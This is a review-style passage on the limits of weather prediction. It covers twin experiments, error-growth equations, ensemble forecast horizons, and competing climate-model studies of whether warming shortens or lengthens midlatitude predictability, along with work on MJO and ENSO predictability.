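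| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Partly, on a 9 km grid | A tenth of today's error | Saturation of midlatitude winds | 14 to 15 days |
| Selz, 2019 | Formula with a random element | Random thunderstorms only | 80% of saturation, midlatitude winds | About 17 days |

The measures differ, so the estimates agree less closely than they appear to. By the relation between error and correlation given earlier, the ACC is about 0.2 when error energy reaches 80% of saturation and close to zero at full saturation. At a limit of 17 days on either measure, nearly all skill is therefore gone, and useful skill ends several days earlier.

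Models that represent thunderstorms with a non-random formula give limits that are too long. When Selz removed the random element, early errors were about half as large and the limit was about 10% longer, a difference of nearly two days. In *Flow-dependence of the intrinsic predictability limit and its relevance to forecast busts*, Craig (2023) reports that errors in a 40 km model with the usual formula grew far too slowly compared with global forecasts on a 2.5 km grid. With a new random formula, error growth closely matched the fine-grid forecasts over three days. Even grids of a few kilometres are too coarse to represent individual updraughts, so Zhang and colleagues think their estimate may be slightly optimistic.

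Other biases make the limit look too short. Judt took the saturation level from a reanalysis with a grid of about 80 km, which may set the level too low because it omits small-scale variation. Comparing runs point by point can also hide useful skill. On day 7.5, Typhoon Son-Tinh was in almost the same place and looked much the same in two of Judt's runs, even though errors at that scale were already close to saturation.

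### How much better observations could add

Zhang and colleagues summarised the growth of errors with an equation that extends the one Lorenz proposed in 1982:

dε/dt = (aε + b) × (1 − ε)

Here ε is the error energy as a share of its saturation value, a is the growth rate of errors in large weather systems, and b is the error that thunderstorms and other small-scale processes keep adding. *A New Theoretical Framework for Understanding Multiscale Atmospheric Predictability* (Sun and Zhang, 2020) links the a term to the k^(−3) part of the energy spectrum and the b term to the k^(−5/3) part. The fitted a was larger for the winter dates and b was larger for the summer ones, as expected if temperature contrasts drive a and convection drives b.

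The time from a starting error ε₀ to a later error ε₁ is

T = [1 ÷ (a + b)] × ln{[(aε₁ + b)(1 − ε₀)] ÷ [(aε₀ + b)(1 − ε₁)]}

Because b is greater than zero, T stays finite even if ε₀ is zero. The table uses a = 0.7 and b = 0.0006 per day, illustrative values that roughly reproduce the saturation times in the ECMWF ensembles. Energy is proportional to the square of the error, so halving the starting error cuts ε₀ to a quarter.

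| Cut in starting error | ε₀ | Days until ε reaches 0.95 | Days gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 10.6 | – |
| 20% | 0.0064 | 11.2 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.0025 | 12.3 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 0.0001 | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 0.000001 | 14.3 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 0 | 14.3 | 3.6 |

Zhang and colleagues' own estimates are slightly higher, at about one day for a 20% cut in initial error, two days for a 50% cut and up to five days for a 90% cut. The last two rows of the table are an extrapolation, because the study's ensembles never started with less than a tenth of today's error. The equation also assumes that b stays the same however small the error becomes.

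Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022), in *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather*, tested much smaller errors. They scaled ECMWF's estimates of starting uncertainty for 12 dates between October 2016 and September 2017 to 100%, 50%, 20%, 10% and 0.1%. For each date and uncertainty level, they ran five forecasts with a 40 km global model that included random thunderstorms, and recorded when the midlatitude wind error reached half its saturation energy. A near-perfect starting state delayed this point by four to five days, and cutting the starting uncertainty by 90% achieved nearly all of that gain.

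The cause of error growth also changed at about 10%. Above that level, most early growth came from errors in the large-scale winds, and thunderstorms mattered little on average. Below it, heat released in clouds and the outflow from storms dominated, and errors grew very rapidly at small scales. The butterfly effect sets the final limit on predictability but has little influence on an average forecast today, because errors that begin in thunderstorms take three or four days to grow as large as the errors already in ECMWF's starting states.

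Michael Riemer, one of the study's authors, recommends more atmospheric observations, possibly from satellites, in Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *The limits of weather forecasting* (2024). Cutting initial-condition errors by 90% would add four or five days, equal to several decades of progress at the historical rate. But Zhang and colleagues say errors that small are probably beyond the reach of future analyses. A 50% cut, worth about two days, is a more realistic aim. Both estimates assume a perfect model.

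### Why some forecasts fail within days

Averages over the midlatitudes can hide failed forecasts of individual storms. Lloveras, Durran and Doyle, in *The Two- to Four-Day Predictability of Midlatitude Cyclones* (2023), asked what kind of starting error could ruin the forecast of a single cyclone two to four days ahead. They simulated an idealised cyclone on a 4 km grid and, as it began to deepen, added one of two errors with equal energy. One was a wave pattern at the smallest scale the grid could resolve, placed where rain was falling. The other was a large-scale error found with an adjoint model, which works backwards from a feature of the forecast, here the low pressure at the cyclone's centre, to the changes in the starting state that would alter it most.

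When the initial errors were about as large as those in today's analyses, the large-scale error substantially changed the cyclone's position, strength and rainfall. The small-scale error moved individual thunderstorm cells but barely changed the cyclone. The large-scale flow determined where later thunderstorms formed, and it had hardly changed, so the early differences faded. Lloveras and colleagues conclude that these forecast failures resemble the sensitive dependence in Lorenz's 1963 system more than the butterfly effect he described in 1969.

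They also question how quickly the three-stage process can affect a forecast. In the 2007 simulations behind it, tiny errors took a day and a half to change the 500 hPa height by about 10 m, roughly the size of the starting error that other researchers had linked to a failed six-day forecast for Europe. A thunderstorm error thus needs a day or two to grow as large as an ordinary analysis error. Errors in the 2007 simulations also probably grew unrealistically fast, because the storm developed in air up to 12 times as unstable as in Lloveras and colleagues' simulation.

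An adjoint model selects the most damaging error of a given size, so the comparison shows how much damage large-scale errors can do rather than how much they typically do. It also covers only one idealised cyclone. Craig's project aimed to find out whether some of the poorest real forecasts are already constrained by the intrinsic limit, but it had not reported an answer by June 2023.

### Ensembles that keep some skill for three weeks

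The two-week limit applies to a single forecast of the weather at a particular moment. *The Forecast Skill Horizon* (Buizza and Leutbecher, 2015) applied a less demanding test to ECMWF's monthly ensemble forecasts. It defined the horizon as the lead time at which an ensemble stops being more skilful, on average, than a forecast based on the range of weather normal for the season. The horizon was 16 to 23 days for conditions at single grid points and moments, and much longer for averages over time and area. These figures come from one year of forecasts, according to an account of a talk by Buizza published by CMA Library (2017), the library of China's weather service.

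An ensemble can still pass this test after a single forecast has become nearly useless. By the relation given earlier, the single forecast has a mean squared error of 2A²(1 − r), where A is the activity and r is the correlation between forecast and real departures. Multiplying the forecast's departures by r lowers the error to A²(1 − r²). Whenever r is above zero, this is less than A², the error of always predicting the norm. Averaging an ensemble has much the same effect.

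With the 94 m activity used earlier and a correlation of 0.2, the error is 119 m for the single forecast, 92 m for the shrunken forecast, and 94 m for the norm. The shrunken forecast's 2 m gain over the norm is detectable over many forecasts but would help little in planning for a particular day. Averages over a week or a large region keep skill longer because they remove the small, fast features that become unpredictable first.

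Buizza and Leutbecher measured real forecasts, which include model errors, so a better system might extend the horizon they found. Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* describes a much longer limit proposed by Zoltan Toth and Wei Zhang. They estimate that sunlight replaces all the energy in the atmosphere in about 129 days, and argue that no trace of the starting state can survive longer than that. This upper bound deliberately leaves out how errors grow. In the twin experiments, storms and thunderstorms destroy the information in the starting state much sooner.

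## Climate-model experiments: does warming speed up error growth in midlatitudes?

Researchers run twin experiments and ensemble forecasts in models of a warmer atmosphere to find out whether warming changes the two-to-three-week limit on forecasting midlatitude weather. The two best-known studies reached opposite conclusions. One found that errors saturate sooner as the climate warms, and the other found that pressure patterns become slightly easier to forecast. The studies used different definitions of predictability and different methods of warming the atmosphere.

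### The Eady growth rate

After the first day or two, errors grow mainly with midlatitude storms. Emanuel (2017), in *How will Climate Change Affect Weather Forecasting?*, pointed out that the limits of prediction depend on how fast such disturbances grow, which in turn depends on the climate. For midlatitude storms, the usual estimate is the Eady growth rate, which the British meteorologist Eric Eady derived in 1949:

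σ = 0.31 × f × (dU/dz) ÷ N

The Coriolis parameter, f, measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. It is zero at the equator and about 0.0001 per second at 45° latitude. The wind shear, dU/dz, is the rate at which the westerly wind strengthens with height. The buoyancy frequency, N, measures how strongly the air resists vertical movement. In stable air, a parcel pushed upwards sinks back and oscillates at this frequency. With the factor 0.31, the formula gives the growth rate of the fastest-growing wave in Eady's simplified atmosphere, where the wind increases steadily with height.

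Suppose the wind strengthens by 30 m/s over 10 km, so that dU/dz is 0.003 per second, and N is 0.01 per second. Then

σ = 0.31 × 0.0001 × 0.003 ÷ 0.01 = 0.0000093 per second

Multiplying by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives a rate of about 0.8 per day, so a storm growing at that rate doubles in strength in about 21 hours. With these values, the fastest-growing wave is about 3,900 km long, close to the wavelength at which errors peaked in the simulation that Rotunno and colleagues reanalysed. Errors in recent models take longer to double, partly because many places have no developing storm at any given time.

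If how long a forecast stays useful is inversely proportional to the rate at which errors grow, a 5% faster rate shortens a ten-day horizon to 10 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 9.5 days. A change of a few per cent is therefore worth looking for, though its effect on forecasts would be modest.

### Why warming pulls the rate both ways

Wind shear in the midlatitudes comes from the temperature contrast between the tropics and the poles and is nearly proportional to it. A shear of 30 m/s over 10 km of height corresponds to a contrast of about 8 °C per 1,000 km. Warming weakens the contrast near the surface, where the Arctic warms faster than the tropics, partly because sea ice retreats. About 10 km up, the contrast grows because the tropics warm faster there, as thunderstorms carry up more water vapour, which releases heat when it condenses.

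A review by Shaw and colleagues describes a "tug of war" between influences on midlatitude storms, according to the RealClimate post *An update on mid-latitude cyclones and climate change* (rasmus, 2016). Suppose half of the 30 m/s increase in wind speed with height occurs below 5 km and half above. If the lower half weakens by 10% and the upper half strengthens by 10%, the total is unchanged. The net change then depends on small differences between two larger changes, which climate models do not all simulate in the same way.

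Stability is a third influence. Extra warming high up makes the air more stable, which raises N and slows storm growth. If the shear does not change, a 3% rise in N lowers the Eady growth rate by about 3%.

Moisture works in the other direction, because heat released in clouds makes storms grow faster. Warmer air at the same relative humidity contains more water vapour, so storms have more of this heat to draw on. In *On the sensitivities of idealized moist baroclinic waves to environmental temperature*, Kirshbaum, Merlis and colleagues call the finding that cloud heating speeds up storm growth nearly universal. They also noted that few if any studies had systematically varied the temperature to see how storms respond.

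The basic Eady rate leaves out both this heat and the first stage of error growth, which happens inside thunderstorms. Zhang and colleagues' equation includes thunderstorm errors (b) as well as growth in large weather systems (a). The table shows the effect of changing the earlier illustrative values one at a time, assuming that a rises and falls with the Eady rate.

| Change | Days to 95% of saturation, with a starting error like today's | Days to 95% of saturation, with a perfect start |
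|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 14.3 |
| a rises by 5% | 10.1 | 13.7 |
| a falls by 5% | 11.2 | 15.0 |
| b doubles | 10.5 | 13.3 |

A few degrees of warming is unlikely to double b, since air can hold only about 7% more water vapour for each degree. But the last row shows that more vigorous thunderstorms would shorten the intrinsic limit by a day while hardly affecting today's forecasts. Warming could therefore reduce intrinsic predictability and leave practical predictability almost unchanged.

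### Warming and cooling the sea in a climate model

*Midlatitude Error Growth in Atmospheric GCMs* (Sheshadri, Borrus and two colleagues, 2021) is the best-known study of this question. It used two global models. The simpler one was a dry dynamical core, which solves the equations of motion for air without water vapour, clouds or realistic sunlight and instead nudges temperatures towards a fixed pattern. The other, AM4, is a full climate model from the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory with a grid spacing of about 100 km.

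In the dry-core experiment, the temperature contrast between the equator and the poles ranged from 10 to 70 °C, with 60 °C as the standard setting. As the contrast increased, the Eady rate rose and errors took less time to saturate. This is the cleaner of the two experiments because very little else changed. Stability also rose with the contrast, which on its own would have slowed error growth, but the increase in wind shear outweighed this effect.

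The dry core does not give a realistic length for the predictability limit. At its standard setting, errors took 65 to 70 days to saturate, compared with 20 to 25 days in AM4. The Eady rate was 2.8 times as high in AM4 as in the dry core, which is close to the ratio of the two saturation times. This supports the link between storm growth and error growth, although the models also differ in their grids and in whether they include moisture.

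For AM4, the group prescribed the sea surface temperature and changed it in two ways:

- In eight setups they warmed or cooled every sea by the same amount, from 1 to 4 °C.
- In eight more they used an idealised pattern that peaks at the equator and falls to zero at 60° north and south, and made its peak 4 to 16 °C warmer or cooler.

The experiments used 17 setups, including a base case similar to the present climate, for a total of 98 runs of 100 days each. Runs within a setup differed only in the random noise of about 0.03 °C added to their starting temperatures.

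The group measured the root-mean-square difference in temperature and westerly wind between runs at 45° north, in a lower layer (850 to 500 hPa) and an upper layer (500 to 200 hPa). The saturation time is the day on which this difference stops growing. In AM4, the saturation time fell as the climate warmed, from 28 days in the coldest run to 17 in the warmest. The trend appeared with both ways of changing the sea temperature.

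The table gives the group's figures for the seas that warmed or cooled most at the equator. The group's Eady rates appear to leave out the factor 0.31, so the table restores it and converts the units. All values are averages over several levels of the atmosphere.

| Change at the equator | Wind change over 10 km | N, per second | Eady rate, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| −16 °C | 19 m/s | 0.0136 | 0.44 |
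| −8 °C | 19 m/s | 0.0135 | 0.42 |
| Base case | 23 m/s | 0.0136 | 0.50 |
| +4 °C | 26 m/s | 0.0138 | 0.54 |
| +8 °C | 30 m/s | 0.0142 | 0.60 |
| +12 °C | 33 m/s | 0.0143 | 0.64 |
| +16 °C | 32 m/s | 0.0148 | 0.60 |

Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the faster growth to increases in both stability and wind shear, modified by moisture. In the Eady formula, however, only the increase in shear speeds up growth, because higher stability (N) lowers the rate. The rate fell in the hottest setup, where N rose further and the shear decreased. The Eady rate explains only part of the change in saturation time. If saturation time were inversely proportional to the rate, it would have fallen from 28 days in the coldest run to about 20 in the warmest, but it fell to 17. Moisture may account for some of the rest.

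The paper shows the loss of predictability per degree of warming only in a chart. Stanford University's press release, *Climate of chaos*, gives a loss of about one day for every 3 °C of warming for precipitation and every 5 °C for wind and temperature. These rates are rough, since a fall from 28 to 17 days at one day per 5 °C would take 55 °C of warming, and the experiments changed sea temperature by at most 16 °C in either direction.

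Saturation time is also hard to determine to the day, because error approaches its ceiling gradually and the date depends on the rule for deciding when it has arrived. In the equation used above, with a perfect start, the error reaches 90% of saturation after 13.2 days and 99% after 16.6. That gap of more than three days is larger than the effect of 10 °C of warming on wind forecasts at Stanford's rate. The trend is still meaningful if the rule is consistent. But most of the warmer and cooler setups had only two to four runs, and the model saved its output once a day, so individual saturation times are uncertain.

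A bigger concern is that the warming in these runs may not resemble global warming. In the setups with the largest temperature changes, the tropics warmed and the seas near the poles did not. This strengthens the temperature contrast between them at every height, whereas in real warming the contrast near the surface weakens. The uniform setups avoid that problem, but they leave out the extra warming of the Arctic. The experiment therefore mostly represents the changes that speed storms up, rather than those that slow them down.

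Another weakness is that AM4 represents thunderstorms with a formula, an approach that usually made small errors grow too slowly in twin experiments. This may be why AM4's limit of 20 to 25 days is longer than most estimates. For the same reason, the model could also understate the effect of warming on thunderstorm errors, in which case the true loss of intrinsic predictability would be larger.

Sheshadri and colleagues also looked briefly at a more realistic scenario, using one climate model with moderate greenhouse gas emissions. The Eady rate rose towards the end of this century, but they had data for only two levels of the atmosphere, too few to separate changes near the surface from those aloft.

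### Forecasting the weather of a simulated future

In *How Global Warming Changes the Difficulty of Synoptic Weather Forecasting*, Scher and Messori (2020) summarised a study they had published the year before. They took the daily weather from a climate model under a historical scenario and a business-as-usual scenario for this century. From each day's weather, they ran a ten-member, ten-day ensemble forecast with a separate weather prediction model and recorded the spread of its members. The spread measures how difficult a forecast is without requiring observations, which don't exist for future weather.

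Six-day forecasts of sea-level pressure had less spread in the future climate across the midlatitudes and polar regions, particularly in the northern hemisphere, and more spread in the tropics. In the northern extratropics, spread decreased in all four seasons, and results for other lead times were similar. The distribution of daily spreads shifted down without changing shape, so the improvement was not limited to a few unusually predictable days. A future forecast would take about eight hours longer to reach the spread that a six-day forecast has now.

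Scher and Messori attribute this gain to a weaker temperature contrast between the equator and the North Pole. In their historical simulation, seasons with a smaller contrast had less forecast uncertainty on average. When they extended that relationship to the smaller contrast of the future climate, it matched the lower uncertainty there. This makes the explanation more convincing than a before-and-after comparison alone would, but it still rests on one climate model's projection of the contrast.

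Scher and Messori found, however, that weekly summer rainfall totals might become significantly harder to predict in most regions. Stockholm University's press release, *Climate changes make some aspects of weather forecasting increasingly difficult* (2019), describes this as greater uncertainty about summer downpours and stresses the flood risk. Much summer rain falls from thunderstorms, which depend more on moisture and local instability than on the temperature contrast between the equator and the pole, so a weaker contrast would do little to make them easier to forecast.

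An earlier study with a similar design had more mixed results. In *Changes to intrinsic weather forecast uncertainty in one scenario* (2016), McLay, Reynolds and colleagues started ensembles from weather simulated by a climate model in an extreme warming scenario. A conference abstract that appears to describe the same project, *Changes to the intrinsic predictability of weather under extreme climate change* (2015), reports that the ensembles had statistically identical starting errors in the early and late twenty-first century. Differences in spread between the two periods therefore had to come from the atmosphere or from chance.

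McLay and colleagues found that winter uncertainty increased around the poles and at the height of the jet stream, in some cases with much faster peak growth. Summer uncertainty increased in measures that include moisture. For many variables that describe ordinary weather systems, uncertainty fell. The researchers call the changes "fairly nuanced" and consider their estimate conservative because their climate model warms less than most others.

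Opposing changes in the temperature contrast between the tropics and the poles would explain this pattern fairly well. A stronger contrast aloft would speed up error growth around the jet stream, while a weaker contrast below would slow it nearer the surface, where Scher and Messori measured pressure. The increase around the poles in winter is harder to explain this way. McLay and colleagues did not test this explanation, which is inferred from the mechanism.

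### Do the two results conflict?

Sheshadri's group measured how long errors take to saturate, while Scher and Messori measured how large they are after a given number of days. The two measures can change independently. For example, errors saturate at a lower level in a climate with weaker highs and lows. If they still grow towards that level at the same relative pace, they are smaller on every day of the forecast but take just as long to saturate.

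For example, if the anomalies shrank by 9% and nothing else changed, the 53 m error of the real six-day forecasts used earlier would fall to about 48 m. The saturation time and the correlation between forecast and real anomalies would stay the same, so the smaller error alone would wrongly suggest that forecasts had improved.

If errors grow as in Zhang and colleagues' equation, a 9% reduction would also be enough to explain the eight-hour gain that Scher and Messori found. Slower error growth could explain it too. If every stage of error growth took 5.6% longer, errors would take six and a third days to reach the size they now reach in six, and a saturation time of 17 days would become about 18. Scher and Messori's result is therefore compatible with either no change in the predictability limit or an increase of about a day.

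A weaker temperature contrast both slows the growth of storms and leaves them weaker, so a smaller spread in the warmer climate does not by itself show that errors grow more slowly. To separate the two effects, researchers could divide the spread in each climate by the typical difference between unrelated states in that climate. If this ratio also fell with warming, errors would be growing more slowly.

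As Camargo (2022) describes in *Quantifying changes in midlatitude subseasonal prediction skill*, Mayer and Barnes trained a machine-learning method on climate simulations to predict the 500 hPa height over the North Pacific and North Atlantic from tropical rainfall three weeks earlier. Under warming, the method's skill changed mainly because seasonal variability changed. This result shows that changes in measured skill can come from changes in variability, but it isn't evidence about the predictability limit, because three-week forecasts that rely on the tropics are a different problem from day-to-day error growth.

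The table sets the three studies side by side.

| | McLay and colleagues | Sheshadri and colleagues | Scher and Messori |
|---|---|---|---|
| How they changed the climate | Extreme warming scenario | Imposed sea temperatures, warmer or cooler | Business-as-usual scenario |
| Temperature contrast between equator and pole | As projected by one climate model | Unchanged at the sea surface, or stronger with warming | Weaker in the northern hemisphere |
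| Measure | Ensemble spread and its growth rate | Days until errors saturate | Ensemble spread up to day 10 |
| Effect of warming on midlatitude winds or pressure | Mixed | Saturation comes sooner | Spread at day 6 comes 8 hours later |
| Effect on rain | More uncertainty in summer moisture measures | Saturation comes sooner | Weekly summer totals harder to predict |

The different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. As the climate warmed, the temperature contrast weakened in Scher and Messori's scenario but strengthened in Sheshadri's setups with the largest changes. According to the Eady formula, errors should grow more slowly in the first case and faster in the second, so both results are consistent with the same theory. The dispute is mainly about whether the contrast will weaken or strengthen in the real atmosphere at the heights that matter for storms. The studies agree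 on the direction of change for rain, where the contrast matters less.

Which definition is useful depends on the question. A wind farm operator using tomorrow's forecast cares about the absolute size of its likely error, and benefits from a calmer climate. To judge how far ahead a forecast can tell one week's weather from another, we need to compare the error with normal variability. Sheshadri's measure is closer to this second use, but it describes the very end of the forecast range, long after single forecasts have stopped being useful.

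### What the press made of it

Some of the coverage, including Stanford's press release, treated one model experiment as a prediction. The experiment does not support the release's suggestion that warming could push reliable ten-day forecasts "out of reach". At the rate Stanford reported, 3 °C of warming shortens the 20-to-25-day predictability limit for wind and temperature by 0.6 days. If the loss is proportional at shorter ranges, a ten-day forecast becomes about six hours shorter, a quarter of the lead time that forecasters have gained in a typical decade.

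The release also mentions that some US cities have warmed by more than 2 °C since 1970 and links shorter forecast ranges to places that warm beyond their historical norms. But a city's average temperature is a poor guide to how long its weather stays predictable, because error growth depends on the temperature contrast across thousands of kilometres and on the air's stability and moisture.

Shiloh's Stanford magazine article *Cloudy with a chance of chaos* and TweakTown's *Warming climate expected to degrade forecasting abilities* both present the shorter forecast range as established. OnlySky's *You think weather forecasting is bad now?* imagines a world in 2070 where forecasting is "just about impossible", though none of the experiments suggests anything close to that.

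Scher made the opposite claim in a talk titled *Does climate change make weather forecasting easier?* The talk's abstract states that warming "will actually increase" predictability outside the tropics, while the paper says only that it could. PreventionWeb's *Climate change could make weather harder to predict* is more careful than most. It quotes an outside scientist, Simpson, who called for a more realistic representation of climate change and for tests by season and region. Simpson also said that forecasts might become more reliable in some places.

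### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a replication of Sheshadri's paper in the five years since it came out. There also appears to be no twin experiment that compares today's climate with a warmer one on a grid fine enough to simulate thunderstorms directly. Judt ran his 4 km twin experiment only for present-day weather. Garny's *Intrinsic Predictability From the Troposphere to the Mesosphere/Lower Thermosphere (MLT)* (2025) used a 20 km grid to compare error growth at different heights, up to about 120 km, in a single southern winter and spring. Newer work on warming tends to address longer timescales. For example, US CLIVAR's *Historical and projected changes in climate predictability* describes a study of seasonal predictability from 1920 to 2100.

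Some simulations of a warmer world have the necessary resolution. *Impact of warmer sea surface temperature on the global pattern* describes two year-long runs of a kilometre-scale global model, one with today's sea temperatures and one with seas 4 °C warmer. Intense thunderstorms, with updraughts faster than 10 m/s, were more frequent in the warmer run. The study examined the storms but did not measure error growth.

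Researchers could test whether more frequent intense storms make errors saturate sooner by copying the model's state on several dates in each year, adding a tiny error and running the copies for three weeks. A second pair of runs would need a realistic pattern of sea temperature and sea ice, because uniformly warmer seas would leave out the extra warming of the Arctic. Reporting the error both in absolute terms and as a share of its saturation level would show whether any change came from faster growth or from a different amount of variability.

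## Weather records and slower patterns: other signs of changing predictability

Researchers can also estimate predictability from weather records, without running any forecasts. They find past days with similar weather and compare how the weather developed afterwards, a method Lorenz applied to the atmosphere in 1969. Several studies of records and climate simulations suggest that warming makes large or slow weather patterns more predictable. Few of them measure the growth of day-to-day errors that sets the two-week limit.

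### Counting the ways the weather can develop

The method needs a long series of weather maps, such as daily maps of sea-level pressure. For a given day, researchers measure how far its map is from every other map in the series and keep the closest matches. They then check how quickly the matches run out as they demand closer ones. If the weather near that state could vary in only one way, halving the permitted distance would halve the number of matches. If it could vary in two independent ways, the number would fall to a quarter. In general,

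number of matches within distance r ∝ r^d

The exponent d is the local dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the weather can change from that state. To estimate it, researchers average how far the logarithms of the matches' distances fall below the logarithm of the cut-off, then divide one by that average. If the matches are on average about 8% closer than the cut-off, d is about 1 ÷ 0.08 = 12.5.

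The other measure is persistence, the average number of days the weather stays close to a state before moving away. A lower dimension and a longer persistence both indicate a more predictable state. According to *Exploring the tropical Pacific manifold in models and observations* (2021), the average of d over all states gives the dimension of the whole system, a result researchers have confirmed for the Lorenz system.

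Neither measure gives a forecast limit in days. The dimension counts directions but does not show how fast errors grow along them. Lorenz's 1963 system has only three variables, yet its errors grow exponentially. Even the most similar days in a weather record are also poor matches. With a dimension of 12.5, finding a match twice as close takes a record about 5,800 times as long, or 580,000 years instead of a century. Timing how fast two similar days drift apart reveals little about the growth of tiny errors, because the days already differ too much at the start.

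### The hammam effect

Faranda, Alvarez-Castro and colleagues (2019), in *The hammam effect or how a warm ocean enhances large scale*, applied both measures to sea-level pressure over the North Atlantic and Europe, using three reconstructions of past weather and a large set of climate simulations. The table gives the trends they found.

| Data | Period | Local dimension | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
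| US reanalysis (20CRv2c) | 1851–2014 | Falls | Falls |
| European reanalysis (CERA-20C) | 1900–2010 | Rises | Falls |
| European model run with observed sea temperatures (ERA-20CM) | From 1900 | No trend | No trend |
| Climate models, past climate | 1850–2000 | Falls | Falls |
| Climate models, moderate emissions | 2006–2100 | Falls | No trend |
| Climate models, high emissions | 2006–2100 | Falls | Falls |
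| One climate model, 32 runs, high emissions | 1950–2100 | Falls | No trend |

Where the dimension fell, it fell by about 5 to 8%, mainly in summer and autumn. Faranda and colleagues conclude that the large-scale flow has become more predictable and that this trend will continue.

The records support this only weakly. ERA-20CM uses no daily weather observations, so it is closer to a climate simulation than to a record. The two reanalyses that do use them have opposite trends in dimension. Faranda and colleagues suspect that CERA-20C is flawed because its producers restarted it every ten years, which may have left its ocean unsettled each time, but they did not test this.

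Persistence did not rise in any of the data sets and fell in four, which on its own would make the weather less predictable. The group considers persistence more directly related to actual forecast error than dimension is, but the group's conclusion depends on the dimension having changed more. The dimension also fell about as much under moderate emissions as under high ones, which is surprising if warming is the cause.

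To look for that cause, the group compared two sets of simulations from ten models. Quadrupling carbon dioxide while holding sea temperatures fixed did not significantly change either measure. Warming every sea by 4 °C lowered the dimension, a result the group named after the hammam, or Turkish bath. The group proposes that a warmer ocean strengthens the jet stream and suppresses blocking, in which a stalled area of high pressure diverts the westerly winds. Weather is easier to predict when the jet runs fairly straight from west to east.

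In some experiments, Sheshadri's group also warmed every sea evenly and found that errors saturated sooner. Both results could be right, because a stronger jet might leave the weather fewer directions to develop in while making errors grow faster along them. Scher and Messori, like Faranda's group, found that pressure patterns become easier to forecast, and Messori worked on both studies. But Scher and Messori credited a weaker temperature contrast between equator and pole, which normally goes with a weaker jet, so the agreement between the two studies is less reassuring than it looks.

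Storms and rain barely affect these measures. The maps span 130 degrees of longitude, so the distance between two of them depends mostly on large highs and lows. Two days with nearly the same pressure map can have thunderstorms in quite different places. Faranda and colleagues say their results concern large-scale motion in one region more than ordinary weather forecasting, although both measures correlate with the spread of pressure forecasts. CMCC, an Italian climate research centre involved in the study, adds in its statement *The Hammam effect* that a warmer ocean brings significant changes in rainfall patterns.

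### A more regular tropical oscillation

Some patterns stay predictable well beyond two weeks because they change slowly and a forecast need only describe an average, such as a season's rainfall. García-Morales, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Why is Seasonal Climate Predictable Beyond the Limit of Deterministic Predictability*, estimate that error growth limits forecasts of India's monsoon rainfall to about six months. Yet they find that an index of tropical ocean conditions has a correlation of 0.84 with monsoon rainfall 18 months later. They explain this with a model of two coupled oscillating systems, one of which follows the other after a delay. The correlation probably overstates forecast skill, because the researchers built the index from the same decades of rainfall that it predicts.

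The Madden–Julian Oscillation (MJO) is a vast area of tropical rain and wind that moves eastwards and recurs every 30 to 60 days, a timescale between those of weather and seasons. According to *Deep learning for bias correction of MJO prediction*, it is one of the main sources of forecast skill three to four weeks ahead. The heat released in its clouds sets off waves that travel into the midlatitudes and affect the weather there.

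Du, Subramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Increase in MJO predictability under global warming*, found that the Madden–Julian Oscillation (MJO) became more predictable over the past century and that climate projections continue the trend. They link this to a stronger MJO with more regular cycles. The group's 2023 slides, *Potential Increase in MJO Predictability Under Global Warming*, explain how they measured predictability. They split daily indices of the MJO's strength and position into overlapping runs of three values, then sorted the runs into six patterns by the order of their values, from steadily rising to steadily falling.

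The slides use the series 1, 2, 3, 4, 2, 3, 4, 2 as an example. Of its six runs, three rise steadily (1-2-3 and 2-3-4 twice), two have the order 3-4-2 and one has the order 4-2-3. If p is the share of runs with each order, the entropy is

−(sum of p × log₂ p) = 1.46 bits

If all six orders were equally common, a series would have an entropy of 2.58 bits, while a steadily rising series would have zero. Lower entropy means the same patterns recur more often, which makes the next value easier to predict. Du's group also gave more weight to runs with larger swings.

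The entropy fell in all ten members of the CERA-20C reanalysis. The evidence linking this fall to warming comes from climate models. The group estimated natural variation from a 1,200-year simulation without human influence and compared it with 13 simulations of the past and eight of a high-emissions future. According to Du's conference abstract, most of the trends in the simulated past lay within the natural range, though they tended towards greater predictability. The future runs showed a much stronger shift in that direction. The evidence that strong warming makes the MJO more regular is therefore better than the evidence that warming caused the change already seen, although the 2024 paper attributes that change to warming too.

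CERA-20C is also the reanalysis whose Atlantic trend Faranda's group distrusted. *Investigating Recent Changes in MJO Precipitation and Circulation in Multiple Reanalyses* reports that the strength of the MJO's wind and rain varied in a complicated way across three other data sets. When ECMWF re-forecast past seasons with a single system, its MJO forecasts also improved over the century, but they started from CERA-20C, so they are not independent evidence.

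### Three weeks and one season ahead

In *Quantifying the Effect of Climate Change on Midlatitude Subseasonal Prediction Skill*, Mayer and Barnes found that warming substantially changed the skill of three-week forecasts in some midlatitude regions. They studied the northern winter in a large set of runs from one climate model. Their neural networks used tropical rain to predict only whether the 500 hPa height would be above or below normal. Skill changed most in "forecasts of opportunity", when the state of the tropics makes a confident prediction possible, such as during an El Niño. Mayer (2022) points out in *Application of neural networks to subseasonal to seasonal predictability* that an average over all forecasts might have missed these changes.

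El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years and alternates with a cooling called La Niña. It is the main source of seasonal forecast skill in much of the world. In *Linking Projected Changes in Seasonal Climate Predictability and ENSO Amplitude*, Amaya, Maher and colleagues (2025) used five climate models, each with 30 to 100 runs, to study how that skill might change between 1921 and 2100.

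In the method described in the study's preprint, *Future changes in seasonal climate predictability*, the group treats one model run as reality, takes its sea temperatures in a given month and searches the same model's other runs for the ten most similar months. The next 24 months in those ten cases serve as the forecast. As in a twin experiment, there is no model error. Repeating this for every run and month of one 30-year period gave 134,400 forecasts for a model with 40 runs.

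| Climate model | Strength of El Niño and La Niña | Seasonal predictability by 2071–2100 |
|---|---|---|
| CESM1 | Grows until about 2060, then levels off | Higher |
| GFDL-SPEAR | Grows from about 2020 to 2080 | Higher |
| CESM2 | Grows until about 2040, then declines | No clear change |
| MPI-GE | Little change | Little change |
| GFDL-ESM2M | Steady until about 2040, then declines sharply | Lower |

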